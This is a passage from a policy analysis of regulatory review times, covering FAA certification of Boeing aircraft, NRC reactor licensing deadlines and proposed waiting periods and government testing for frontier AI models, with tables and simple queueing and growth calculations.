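The timing also suited the FAA's workload. At 38 aircraft a month, the agency would issue 456 MAX certificates a year, and at 47 it would issue 564, in addition to those for the 787. Without delegation, the higher rate would have required nearly a quarter more of its inspectors' time for the MAX.

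There is little sign that a queue had formed before then. Boeing delivered more airliners in the third quarter of 2025 than in any quarter since 2018, according to AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge*, even though the FAA was still issuing every MAX and 787 certificate until the last two days of the quarter. The production cap and Boeing's own factories probably limited deliveries more than the supply of inspectors did.

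### Three late designs

Approving new designs took much longer. Boeing was waiting for certificates for the 737-7 and 737-10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and for the 777X, a larger long-haul aircraft.

| | 737-7 | 737-10 | 777X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First delivery or service originally planned | 2019 | 2020 or 2021 | 2020 |
| FAA approved the design | 3 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | Still pending in November 2026 |
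| First delivery expected | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Approximate delay | 8 years | 6 to 7 years | 7 years |

According to Mexico Business News' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight*, the review of the 737-7 began in 2018, so it lasted about eight years. The review of the original MAX took just over five years, and the 737-7 is only a shorter version of that plane.

The FAA did more of the work itself, which explains part of the difference. In its statement on the 737-7, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and to the alerting system, the feature for which Boeing had obtained an exception on the original MAX. According to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*, requirements Congress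 introduced after the crashes significantly prolonged the process. Regulation caused this extra time, but it was spent meeting a stricter standard rather than waiting in a queue, so a larger FAA would have removed only some of it.

Boeing also had to redesign the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat the inlet and weaken the structure around it. *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026) lists this fault, the crashes and the overhaul of certification among the causes of the 737-10's delay. Boeing mentions the pandemic too. The FAA could not have approved a satisfactory system before Boeing designed one, however many engineers the agency employed.

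The last stage of certification was quick. Air Data News' *FAA clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 to begin next phase* reports that the FAA authorised the second phase of the 737-10's certification flights just before Christmas 2025. By late July 2026, Boeing had finished those flights and the 737-7's (Boeing, 2026). The FAA approved the 737-7 within days of Boeing's announcement and the 737-10 less than three months after it. The FAA evidently did not take years to decide on completed applications, so any long wait for it must have come earlier, when Boeing needed its agreement on test plans or safety assessments, or its permission to start the next phase.

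### The 777X and the FAA's capacity

The 777X is the best evidence of such a wait. In October 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027 and recorded a $4.9 billion charge. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the delay came from the certification process and not from any new technical issue, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025). AVweb attributed it more specifically to the FAA's slowness in authorising flight tests.

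Ortberg had a reason to prefer this explanation, since he was announcing a large loss. Even if he was right, the authorisations may have been slow because the FAA wanted better evidence than Boeing first provided, rather than because it had too few staff. The expert panel had warned that Boeing was losing senior engineers, which could lower the quality of its certification plans and reports, and poor documents take longer to review.

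By 2026 the 777X also had a technical problem. Tests showed that a seal in its GE9X engine was less durable than GE Aerospace had expected. The company redesigned the seal, which then needed its own FAA approval. In September Ortberg said that some flight tests might slip into 2027, and the German trade report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* attributed the new delay to pending approval of the engines. GE disagreed, and its finance chief said in KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry* that Boeing could use the existing seal for the certification work then under way. By November, ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* reported that Lufthansa would keep flying its older A340-300s until summer 2027 because its new aircraft were late.

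Measuring the FAA's share of these delays would require knowing how long each submission spent with the agency and how long with Boeing, as GAO calculated for drug applications in 1980. Boeing and the FAA have named causes for the delays but have not said how many months each added. The redesign and the new legal requirements explain a large part of the delay to the two MAX variants. It is plausible but unproven that a shortage of FAA engineers delayed the 777X in 2025.

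The FAA's Boeing office remained under the strain that the inspector general had found in 2021. FAA employees told the expert panel that experienced people were leaving and that the agency wasn't replacing them. The panel recommended better retention programmes for the staff who manage Boeing's authorisation. It also doubted whether the FAA could effectively oversee the safety management systems that the 2020 act required. Letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again in 2026 helped the factory inspectors but did little for the engineers and test pilots who review designs.

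In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from 1 June, so the company will continue to make many of the findings on its own aircraft until at least mid-2028. Boeing is also short of experienced reviewers. The panel thought Boeing would need to recruit and train more unit members just to maintain its production rate, and training takes a long time. Delegation lets the FAA draw on a larger pool of engineers, but it can't make up for all the experienced people leaving both the company and the agency.

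## Reactor licensing since 1989 and the 18-month deadline

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to settle more questions before a utility committed money to a particular plant, but it never handed its reviews to applicants as the FAA did. Under rules it introduced in 1989, the NRC can certify a standard design once for use at many sites, and can approve a site before the utility has chosen a reactor. A company that is ready to build then applies for a combined licence, which the NRC's *NEIMA Milestone Schedules of Requested Activities of the Commission* defines as a licence to construct a plant at a specific site and, under certain conditions, to operate it.

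The conditions are mainly inspections and tests, and the company can load fuel once the NRC finds that the finished plant has passed them. This removed much of the risk that a company would complete a reactor and then wait years for a second licence, as the owners of Seabrook did in the 1980s.

### Vogtle 3 and 4

Southern Nuclear received the first combined licence, for two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The dates below are for the first reactor, Unit 3, and come from the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* and the World Nuclear Association's *Vogtle 3*.

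| Stage | Dates | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application to licence | 28 March 2008 to 10 February 2012 | 46 |
| Licence to start of construction | 10 February 2012 to 2 March 2013 | 13 |
| Start of construction to commercial operation | 2 March 2013 to 31 July 2023 | 125 |

The review took a quarter of the 184 months, and construction took two-thirds. If the NRC had decided in 18 months, the reactor might have opened 28 months sooner, but the project would still have lasted 13 years. Regulation can also slow construction, for example when a builder needs approval for a design change, so the NRC may account for more than a quarter of the total time. It was not responsible for the last nine months at Unit 4. According to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*, on 28 July 2023 the agency made the finding that allowed operation, but the unit did not enter commercial service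 until 29 April 2024.

Vogtle was a poor test of the 1989 reform because the standard design wasn't ready. The American Nuclear Society's *A series of firsts delivers new Plant Vogtle units* (2025) dates the AP1000's certification to December 2011, more than three and a half years after Southern applied. The NRC had finished its safety report on the plant that August and held a two-day hearing in September, but it issued the licence only after certifying the design. The review was still fairly quick by the standards of the time. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a group that favours advanced reactors, says the NRC often took five years or more to review a large reactor.

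Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, both at Vogtle. President Trump cited this record in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), as evidence that the agency was holding back nuclear power. But the order also states that the NRC authorised other reactors that never opened, which weakens the argument. Utilities had also stopped ordering reactors by 1979, so the NRC had almost nothing to approve for many years.

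### NuScale, Oklo and the applicant's share of delay

NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, applied for certification of a standard design at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review about 41 months later, in August 2020. It left three technical questions, including one about the steam generators, for whoever applied to build the plant. Certification took another 29 months, until January 2023, because the NRC certifies a design by issuing a regulation. More engineers would have done little to shorten this stage, which requires a public comment period and a vote by the commissioners.

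By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, with 77 megawatts per reactor instead of 50, so it had to apply again. The second review took 22 months, partly because NRC staff already knew the basic design. The approvals have not yet led to a plant in the United States. A group of western utilities planned to build the first one in Idaho but cancelled the project in November 2023, after the estimated cost rose and too few towns agreed to buy the power.

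Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 for a combined licence for a very small reactor in Idaho. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which of the reactor's systems were important to safety. The NRC did not find the design unsafe, and it left Oklo free to apply again.

Extra reviewers might have noticed sooner that the analysis was missing, but they could not have written it. A company with a new type of reactor may not know how much evidence the NRC expects. Kock and Bowman (2025), in *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update*, describe new guidance that encourages staff to explain requirements and suggest other ways of meeting them. They credit this approach with helping the NRC approve a container for transporting radioactive material in under 12 months. For applications like Oklo's,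 better advice at the start would probably save more time than a larger staff.

### Paying by the hour

The NRC charges a reactor company for each hour NRC staff work on its application, whereas the FDA charges a drug company a fixed fee per application, however long the review takes. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* gives the standard rate as $318 an hour and says the agency aims to renew a reactor's licence in under 14,000 hours. At that rate, 14,000 hours cost about $4.5 million.

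In the 2025 order, Trump accused the NRC of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". Hourly billing makes the applicant pay for a slow review, but it gives the agency less reason to delay than he suggested. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and annual charges on existing licence holders cover most of what the hourly fees do not. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, the agency billed $213 million for individual services in fiscal 2025, less than a quarter of the $912 million in its budget that came from fees. Extra staff hours on one application mainly shift costs from the operators of existing plants to the applicant.

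The NRC's fees, unlike the FDA's, did not come with agreed review deadlines, so a start-up with no income had to begin a review without knowing how long it would take or what it would cost. Since October 2025, companies developing advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate of $148 an hour for some of the NRC's work.

### From milestones to deadlines

The NRC's current schedules come from the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, which required the agency to publish a "milestone schedule" for each type of application and to report to Congress on late reviews.

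The ADVANCE Act followed in July 2024. It ordered the NRC to lower its fees for advanced reactors and rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, objected that the new mission amounted to enforcing "only the bare minimum level of regulation", Utility Dive reported. The act also set deadlines for certain combined licences. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC must complete the safety and environmental reports within 18 months, hold public hearings within two years and make a final decision within 25 months.

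Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went further. It directed the NRC to replace its milestones with fixed deadlines of 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for an application to keep an existing one running. The three sets of rules for new reactors use different clocks:

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit | If the NRC is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milestones under the 2019 law, as the NRC revised them in May 2025 | After the NRC has checked and accepted the application | Final safety evaluation | 18 months | It reports to Congress |
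| ADVANCE Act, for approved designs at or beside existing plants | When the NRC formally accepts the application | Final decision | 25 months | The schedule applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Executive order | "First required step in the regulatory process" | Final decision | 18 months | A fixed cap limits the hourly fees it can recover |

In all three cases, the company still can't build if the deadline passes. The order instead penalizes the NRC by capping the fees it can collect, and the agency proposed the necessary caps in 2026. A cap gives applicants a predictable price. But it also cuts off payment when a difficult safety question makes a review longer than expected, which could encourage managers to close the question early.

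The order allows the NRC to pause the deadline only for "applicant failure". The deadline's effect depends heavily on how broadly the agency interprets that phrase, as EPA's suspended reviews of new chemicals showed.

Whether the NRC met the 18-month deadline can also depend on the starting date. Dow's subsidiary applied on 31 March 2025 for a construction permit for the Long Mott project, four small gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical works in Texas. The NRC accepted the application on 12 May and issued the permit on 9 November 2026, three days short of 18 months after acceptance but more than 19 months after the application. If applying is the "first required step", the NRC missed the order's limit.

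The permit also covers only construction. Dow needs a second review for a separate operating licence, whereas the order sets 18 months for a decision on an application "to construct and operate" a reactor.

### How fast the recent reviews were

The NRC's figures for recent reviews measure the time from acceptance of the application to the final safety evaluation. The table adds the Clinch River and Long Mott reviews, which the agency finished after it published those figures.

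| Application | Planned months | Months to safety evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kairos Hermes 1 (test reactor) | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 (test reactors) | 14 | 10 |
| Abilene Christian University (research reactor) | 22 | 21 |
| NuScale US460 (the 77-megawatt design) | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 |
| TVA Clinch River | 17 | about 11 |
| Long Mott | 18 | 17 |

The NRC finished early every time, but it had set the schedules itself. Kock and Bowman acknowledge that the agency's estimates for operating reactors were still too cautious, and its estimates for new ones may have been too. In June 2025 the NRC began setting most schedules at least 15% below the milestone or the historical average, whichever was shorter.

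The improvement also began before the executive order. The NRC finished the first four reviews in the table before Trump signed the order, though it finished NuScale's only one day before. The review of Kemmerer, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, finished nine months ahead of schedule. But NRC staff had finished a draft safety evaluation early and cut four months from the schedule in February 2025, three months before the order, so the order can explain at most about five of the nine months.

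For those later months, the NRC (2025) credits a quicker environmental review and less work by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that Congress made permanent in 1957. The 2025 order told the NRC to cut the committee to the legal minimum and focus it on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Kemmerer has many such issues, so the narrower review may not have missed anything important, but it gave the experts less chance to find problems nobody had anticipated.

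Reusing earlier work saved time with less obvious risk. Hermes 2 is very similar to Hermes 1, and the NRC needed 60% fewer resources to review it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, already had a site for its Clinch River reactor, which the NRC had approved in 2019, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The NRC granted the construction permit in September 2026, 14 months after formally starting its review. Counting the site review would make the total much longer, but TVA completed that part before it needed the permit.

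None of these figures is directly comparable with Vogtle's 46 months, because Southern applied for permission to build and operate together, while TerraPower, TVA and Dow returned to the older two-step route. That route lets a company with an unfinished design start sooner but postpones some of the hardest questions until much of the money has been spent. Fermi America's application for a combined licence for four AP1000s in Texas will provide a better comparison. However, the company has been submitting it in parts since June 2025, which makes it even harder to decide when to start counting the review time.

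Faster permits have not yet led to construction at the two most recently approved sites. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that TVA had not announced a start date and was still negotiating over who would bear the costs. Dow's board has not yet decided whether to build Long Mott, and the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). A permit helps these companies plan and order components, but for now funding limits construction more than NRC review does.

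In May 2025 the NRC exempted the non-nuclear part of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, so the company could build that part while its permit application was under review.

### Routes through the Energy and Defense Departments

The NRC licenses commercial reactors, but the Energy Department and the Defense Department can authorise certain reactors for their own purposes. A company can use this route to build and test a demonstration reactor without an NRC licence, but it still needs NRC approval to sell the same design commercially.

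The 2025 order was meant to make this later review much lighter. If either department had tested a design and shown that it worked safely, the NRC was to review only new risks from commercial use, not those the department had already addressed. The final rule, which the agency announced in October 2026, sounds more cautious. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that applicants may use the departments' analyses and test data, but must still show that they meet NRC requirements. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one.

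Test data from a working reactor is valuable evidence, of a kind the AEC lacked for emergency cooling in the early 1970s. But if the NRC also adopts the Energy Department's safety conclusions, it risks bringing back the AEC's conflict of interest, because the department promotes nuclear power, as the AEC did before Congress split it. The conflict would also arise at an earlier stage, where the public has less opportunity to challenge it.

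### Fewer staff and more applications

The NRC hired 117 people in fiscal 2025 and lost 290, about a tenth of its workforce. Most of the net loss came in the second half of the year, when it hired 12 and lost 175. The 2025 order required staff cuts but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow, so the totals don't show how many people left those teams.

The agency met its schedules anyway, but it had few large applications to review. At the end of 2025 it was preparing for ten more. If ten arrived every year and each took 18 months, Little's law implies that 15 would be under review at any time. The NRC probably could not give each one the attention it gave Kemmerer without more people or much more standardisation. It is also trying out AI tools to search for precedents and compare documents, but it has not published figures on how much time they save in reactor reviews.

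The government's long-term target would require a different licensing system. The order sets a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, which means adding roughly 12 gigawatts a year, or 40 reactors the size of Clinch River's. If each had its own 18-month review, the NRC would have 60 reviews open at once. The order therefore calls for standardised applications and directs the NRC to consider general licences for small reactors. Like other general permits, these would cover a whole category.

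### Who controls the regulator

Congress set up the NRC as an independent commission. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, and the administration requires the agency to submit new regulations to the White House for approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's nuclear orders had compromised the NRC's political independence (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

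Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, rejected this. He told Murphy that the agency followed the administration's general policies, as others do, but made its own regulatory decisions, and that it would take longer than 18 months if safety required.

Both accounts could be true of different parts of the agency. White House approval applies to regulations, and there is no public evidence that the administration dictated the results of the Kemmerer, Clinch River or Long Mott reviews. But reviewers apply those regulations, and they know the president has dismissed a commissioner and wants faster approvals. Undue pressure at Boeing also came from managers and schedules more often than from explicit instructions to approve something unsafe.

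### The rules due in November 2026

The executive order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, so the final versions were due by 23 November 2026. The agency missed that deadline. By POWER Magazine's count, the agency had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven by around May. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the largest, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which was still only a proposal in July. Nieh told Murphy in September that some final rules would not appear until well into 2027.

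In the autumn, besides the rule on demonstration reactors, the NRC shortened contested hearings, in which opponents can challenge a licence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings will begin during the technical review instead of after it, and that most should finish in about a year. This could remove months of waiting without reducing the time engineers spend reviewing the design. But it may be harder for opponents, who will have to argue about a safety case while the staff are still revising it.

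In November the NRC also announced a rule to make the advisory committee's narrower role permanent. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supporting the rule.

The remaining proposals affect the content of safety reviews as well as their speed. The order directs the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and to make it harder for staff to demand design changes once construction has begun. Under these rules, a review could become much shorter simply because the applicant has less to prove.

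### Why the safety record cannot yet settle the question

None of the power reactors that the NRC approved on the new schedules has operated, so there is no safety record to examine. Even when they start, serious accidents should be too rare to show whether the reviews were adequate. Suppose a carefully reviewed reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that damages its core, and a rushed review makes that ten times as likely. Ten of the more dangerous reactors running for 20 years would have an expected 0.2 accidents between them, and the chance of none at all would be

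e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

Two decades without an accident would therefore be quite likely even if the faster reviews had increased the risk tenfold. The evidence on rushed FDA decisions came from hundreds of drugs and was still disputed.

The new designs may also be safer than the old ones. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, expects their coated fuel to contain radioactive material well enough for an emergency zone of 400 metres, compared with ten miles for a conventional plant. If that is right, a shorter review could be reasonable, and these reactors could have a better safety record than Vogtle's even if the NRC examined them less thoroughly.

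Less serious problems will provide earlier evidence. If the staff find major faults when the owners of Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott apply for operating licenses, or if builders have to make expensive corrections during construction, the quick permits will have postponed some of the work rather than eliminated it. For the two plants whose owners have not committed to building, even that evidence may be years away.

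## Review periods and waiting periods for frontier AI

No American law requires an AI company to get approval before releasing a model, so frontier AI has no equivalent of a reactor licence. By December 2026 the two closest substitutes were voluntary. The government offered to test some models before release, and one company, Anthropic, had promised to wait before using its new models to build better ones.

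### From licensing to voluntary review

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Gary Marcus proposed his FDA-style review at the same hearing. Congress adopted neither idea. That October, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but did not make them wait for permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AGORA database of AI policy now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

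Trump returned to the subject because new models were becoming good at hacking. He withdrew a first version of his own order amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 2 June 2026 he signed the version the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

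Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities. A developer can ask for this decision while still working on the model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model before the public does, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before the release to partners, although some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, place them before the public release.

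The order does not let the government block a release, extend the 30 days or require a company to submit a model. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The White House said at the time that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### The secret framework

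Officials had 60 days to work out the details and met the 1 August deadline. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes the result as tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The order does not provide for tests of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's willingness to deceive its developers.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials were talking to Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, but the White House had not confirmed that any of them would submit a model. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework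 for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a small one has to guess. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could reveal methods of attack and let developers train their models to pass. That reason does not apply to procedural details, such as when the 30 days begin or what a company has to hand over.

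It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that nobody outside knew which models it covered. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If most companies do so, the review could delay releases about as much as a legal requirement would. But there is no public record of which companies have taken part, so there is no way to tell whether that has happened.

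### A wait before internal use

A company can keep using a new model in its own research while the government reviews it. The 30 days may therefore delay customers' access without delaying work on the next model, which the company can start building immediately with the new model's help.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction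 in a nuclear reactor.

In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already suggested a version with a much longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had been trained at least nine months earlier. Eli Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The promise allows Anthropic to use the model for safety research and to sell it during those two weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei says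 Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

It also matters whether a rule binds only the company that trained the model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags that apply only to internal use from "uniform" lags that also apply to outside users. Under an internal lag, a rival could buy access on the day of release and use the model for its own AI research while the developer waits. Amodei's proposed law would seem to prevent this because it restricts how anyone may use the model, but Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic.

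The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would combine the two kinds of delay by starting the 60 days only when the company releases the model to the public, as AdamYedidia (2026) summarises in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than selling it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model shouldn't use it for research either. His rule would have had a large effect on Anthropic, which had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, because the 60 days would not have started until it released them.

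### Comparison with the drug review clock

The FDA's review clock limits how long the regulator should take, while Amodei's waiting period sets a minimum time the company must wait. The table compares both with the review under the June order.

| | FDA drug review | Review under the June 2026 order | Amodei's waiting period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it delays | Sale of the drug | Release to trusted partners, and so to everyone else | Use of the model to build more capable ones |
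| Length | A goal of six or ten months | Up to 30 days | 60 to 90 days at first, or 14 in Anthropic's trial |
| What starts the clock | For a new active ingredient, the end of the 60-day filing period | The developer gives the government access | In Anthropic's trial, the end of training |
| Complete submission | The FDA can refuse to file an incomplete application | The order sets no standard | The wait itself requires no submission |
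| Who may stop or extend it | The FDA, for example after substantial new material | The order gives no agency this power | An agency could lengthen it |
| Default rule | The drug stays off the market | The company may release the model | The company may use the model |
| Fast track | Priority review | None, though a review can take less than 30 days | None in Anthropic's trial |
| Who pays | Mostly companies, through user fees | The government, from existing budgets | The company, through slower research |

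The most important difference for pacing AI by oversight capacity is what happens by default when the period ends. If the NSA has too few testers, a company can still release its model after 30 days, so the shortage weakens the tests instead of slowing the industry. Amodei's waiting period would also end on schedule, even if nobody had examined the model.

His other principles would add some examination of each new model. Companies would assess its risks, government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and the government could block a release or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Together with the waiting period, this would resemble the 1938 drug law, under which a company could go ahead unless the FDA objected in time. The number of testers would set the pace of AI only if Congress made companies wait for approval, as it did for drugs in 1962.

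### Designing a clock for AI models

A drug stays the same while the FDA reviews it, but developers keep changing an AI model. During training they save many versions, called checkpoints, and they often keep adjusting the model after release. A rule that sets a review or waiting period therefore has to specify which version starts it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) considers several options for when the waiting period should start and proposes a separate period for each checkpoint. If the first checkpoint started the clock, most of the wait might be over before the finished model existed, and testers would have spent that time on a weaker model. If only the final version counted, they would test the right model but start late. Under the proposal, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code computed from the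 model's exact weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the auditor could detect it if the company swapped in a different model.

This would work as a rolling delay. A company that filed a checkpoint every week under a 60-day rule could, after the first 60 days, start using a new one every week, each about two months old. Training would continue during the wait. The author decided against blocking training too, because companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better methods would accumulate while training was blocked and take effect all at once afterwards.

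Another problem is that Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities" without specifying what to compare them with. If each model is compared with the company's previous one, the company could avoid the wait by dividing a large advance into small steps, none of them significant. The checkpoint proposal prevents this by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so small steps add up. It would exempt models below a minimum level of capability, as too weak to matter, and penalize developers who wrongly claimed an exemption.

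An AI review clock would also need a definition of a complete submission, as the FDA has. Testers may need a version of the model with its safeguards removed, since otherwise they may learn only that it refuses to help. If the clock starts before they have everything they need, a company can use up the 30 days by answering slowly. But if the agency can stop the clock whenever it wants more information, it can formally meet every deadline while companies wait much longer, as EPA did with new chemicals. Publishing both the total time and the time spent waiting for the company would reveal either problem.

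An AI company might need fast-track review of a new model because an older one is already causing damage, whereas the case for fast-tracking drugs is that patients may die while they wait. The checkpoint proposal lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early for a specific incident, and the body that sets the rules then confirms or revokes the decision.

The right length depends on what testers are looking for. The same proposal suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because some faults of more capable models appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. A fixed minimum gives testers no reason to finish early, but it could still lead to a rush like the one before the FDA's deadlines, because researchers will want to start using the model as soon as the minimum ends.

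### Four models in seven weeks

Suppose one company releases four models in seven weeks and each gets a full 30-day review. By Little's law, the average number under review at any moment is

L = λW = (4 ÷ 49 days) × 30 days ≈ 2.4

With enough testers working in parallel, the reviews would delay each model without reducing the number released. A single team that took 30 days per model would finish fewer than two reviews in seven weeks. Companies may release after 30 days even if the review is unfinished, so the team would probably have to cut each review to about 12 days to keep up. If five companies each released a model about every 12 days, about 12 models would be under 30-day review at once.

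The number could be lower because the order covers only models above the NSA's threshold for hacking ability. Suppose the four models are a new flagship, a smaller and cheaper version of it, an image model and an update to the flagship. The flagship is the most likely to qualify. The cheaper version might fall below the threshold, and the image model probably would. The order doesn't say whether an update to a covered model needs another review. If only the flagship and its update count, the average falls to 1.2.

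A fixed threshold would not keep the number of models tested low for long, because cheap models match what flagship models could do a few months earlier. The NSA would then have to raise the threshold or test more models. The review could also miss a very capable model if a company used it internally and never released it.

### How much delay a wait would cause

Several forecasters have estimated how much these measures would slow AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own results, which are medians from wide ranges.

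| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
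| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The results for waiting periods are broadly consistent, but they come from the same model, so one set does not confirm the other. The delay is longer for later milestones because the wait affects more rounds of improvement.

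Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simplified calculation shows how a small handicap of this kind adds up. Suppose AI does all the research, and its ability would grow at a rate r if researchers always used the newest model. If they must use one that is τ (tau) months old, growth settles at a lower rate s, where

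s = r × e^(−sτ)

The last term is the older model's ability as a fraction of the newest model's. With 30-day months, the equation gives these times for ability to double:

| No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 2 months | 2.3 months | 3.1 months |

A 60-day wait adds a little over a month to each doubling in both rows, but the proportional slowdown is much greater when progress is fast. The total delay depends mainly on how many doublings remain, so a 60-day wait can postpone a distant milestone by four months or more.

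Delaying a single training run has a much smaller effect. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, but its researchers kept developing better methods that the later run can use. The postponement also happens only once, whereas in the estimates the 14-day wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The difference between 37 days and two or three therefore doesn't show that a two-week delay has a larger effect than a six-week one. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

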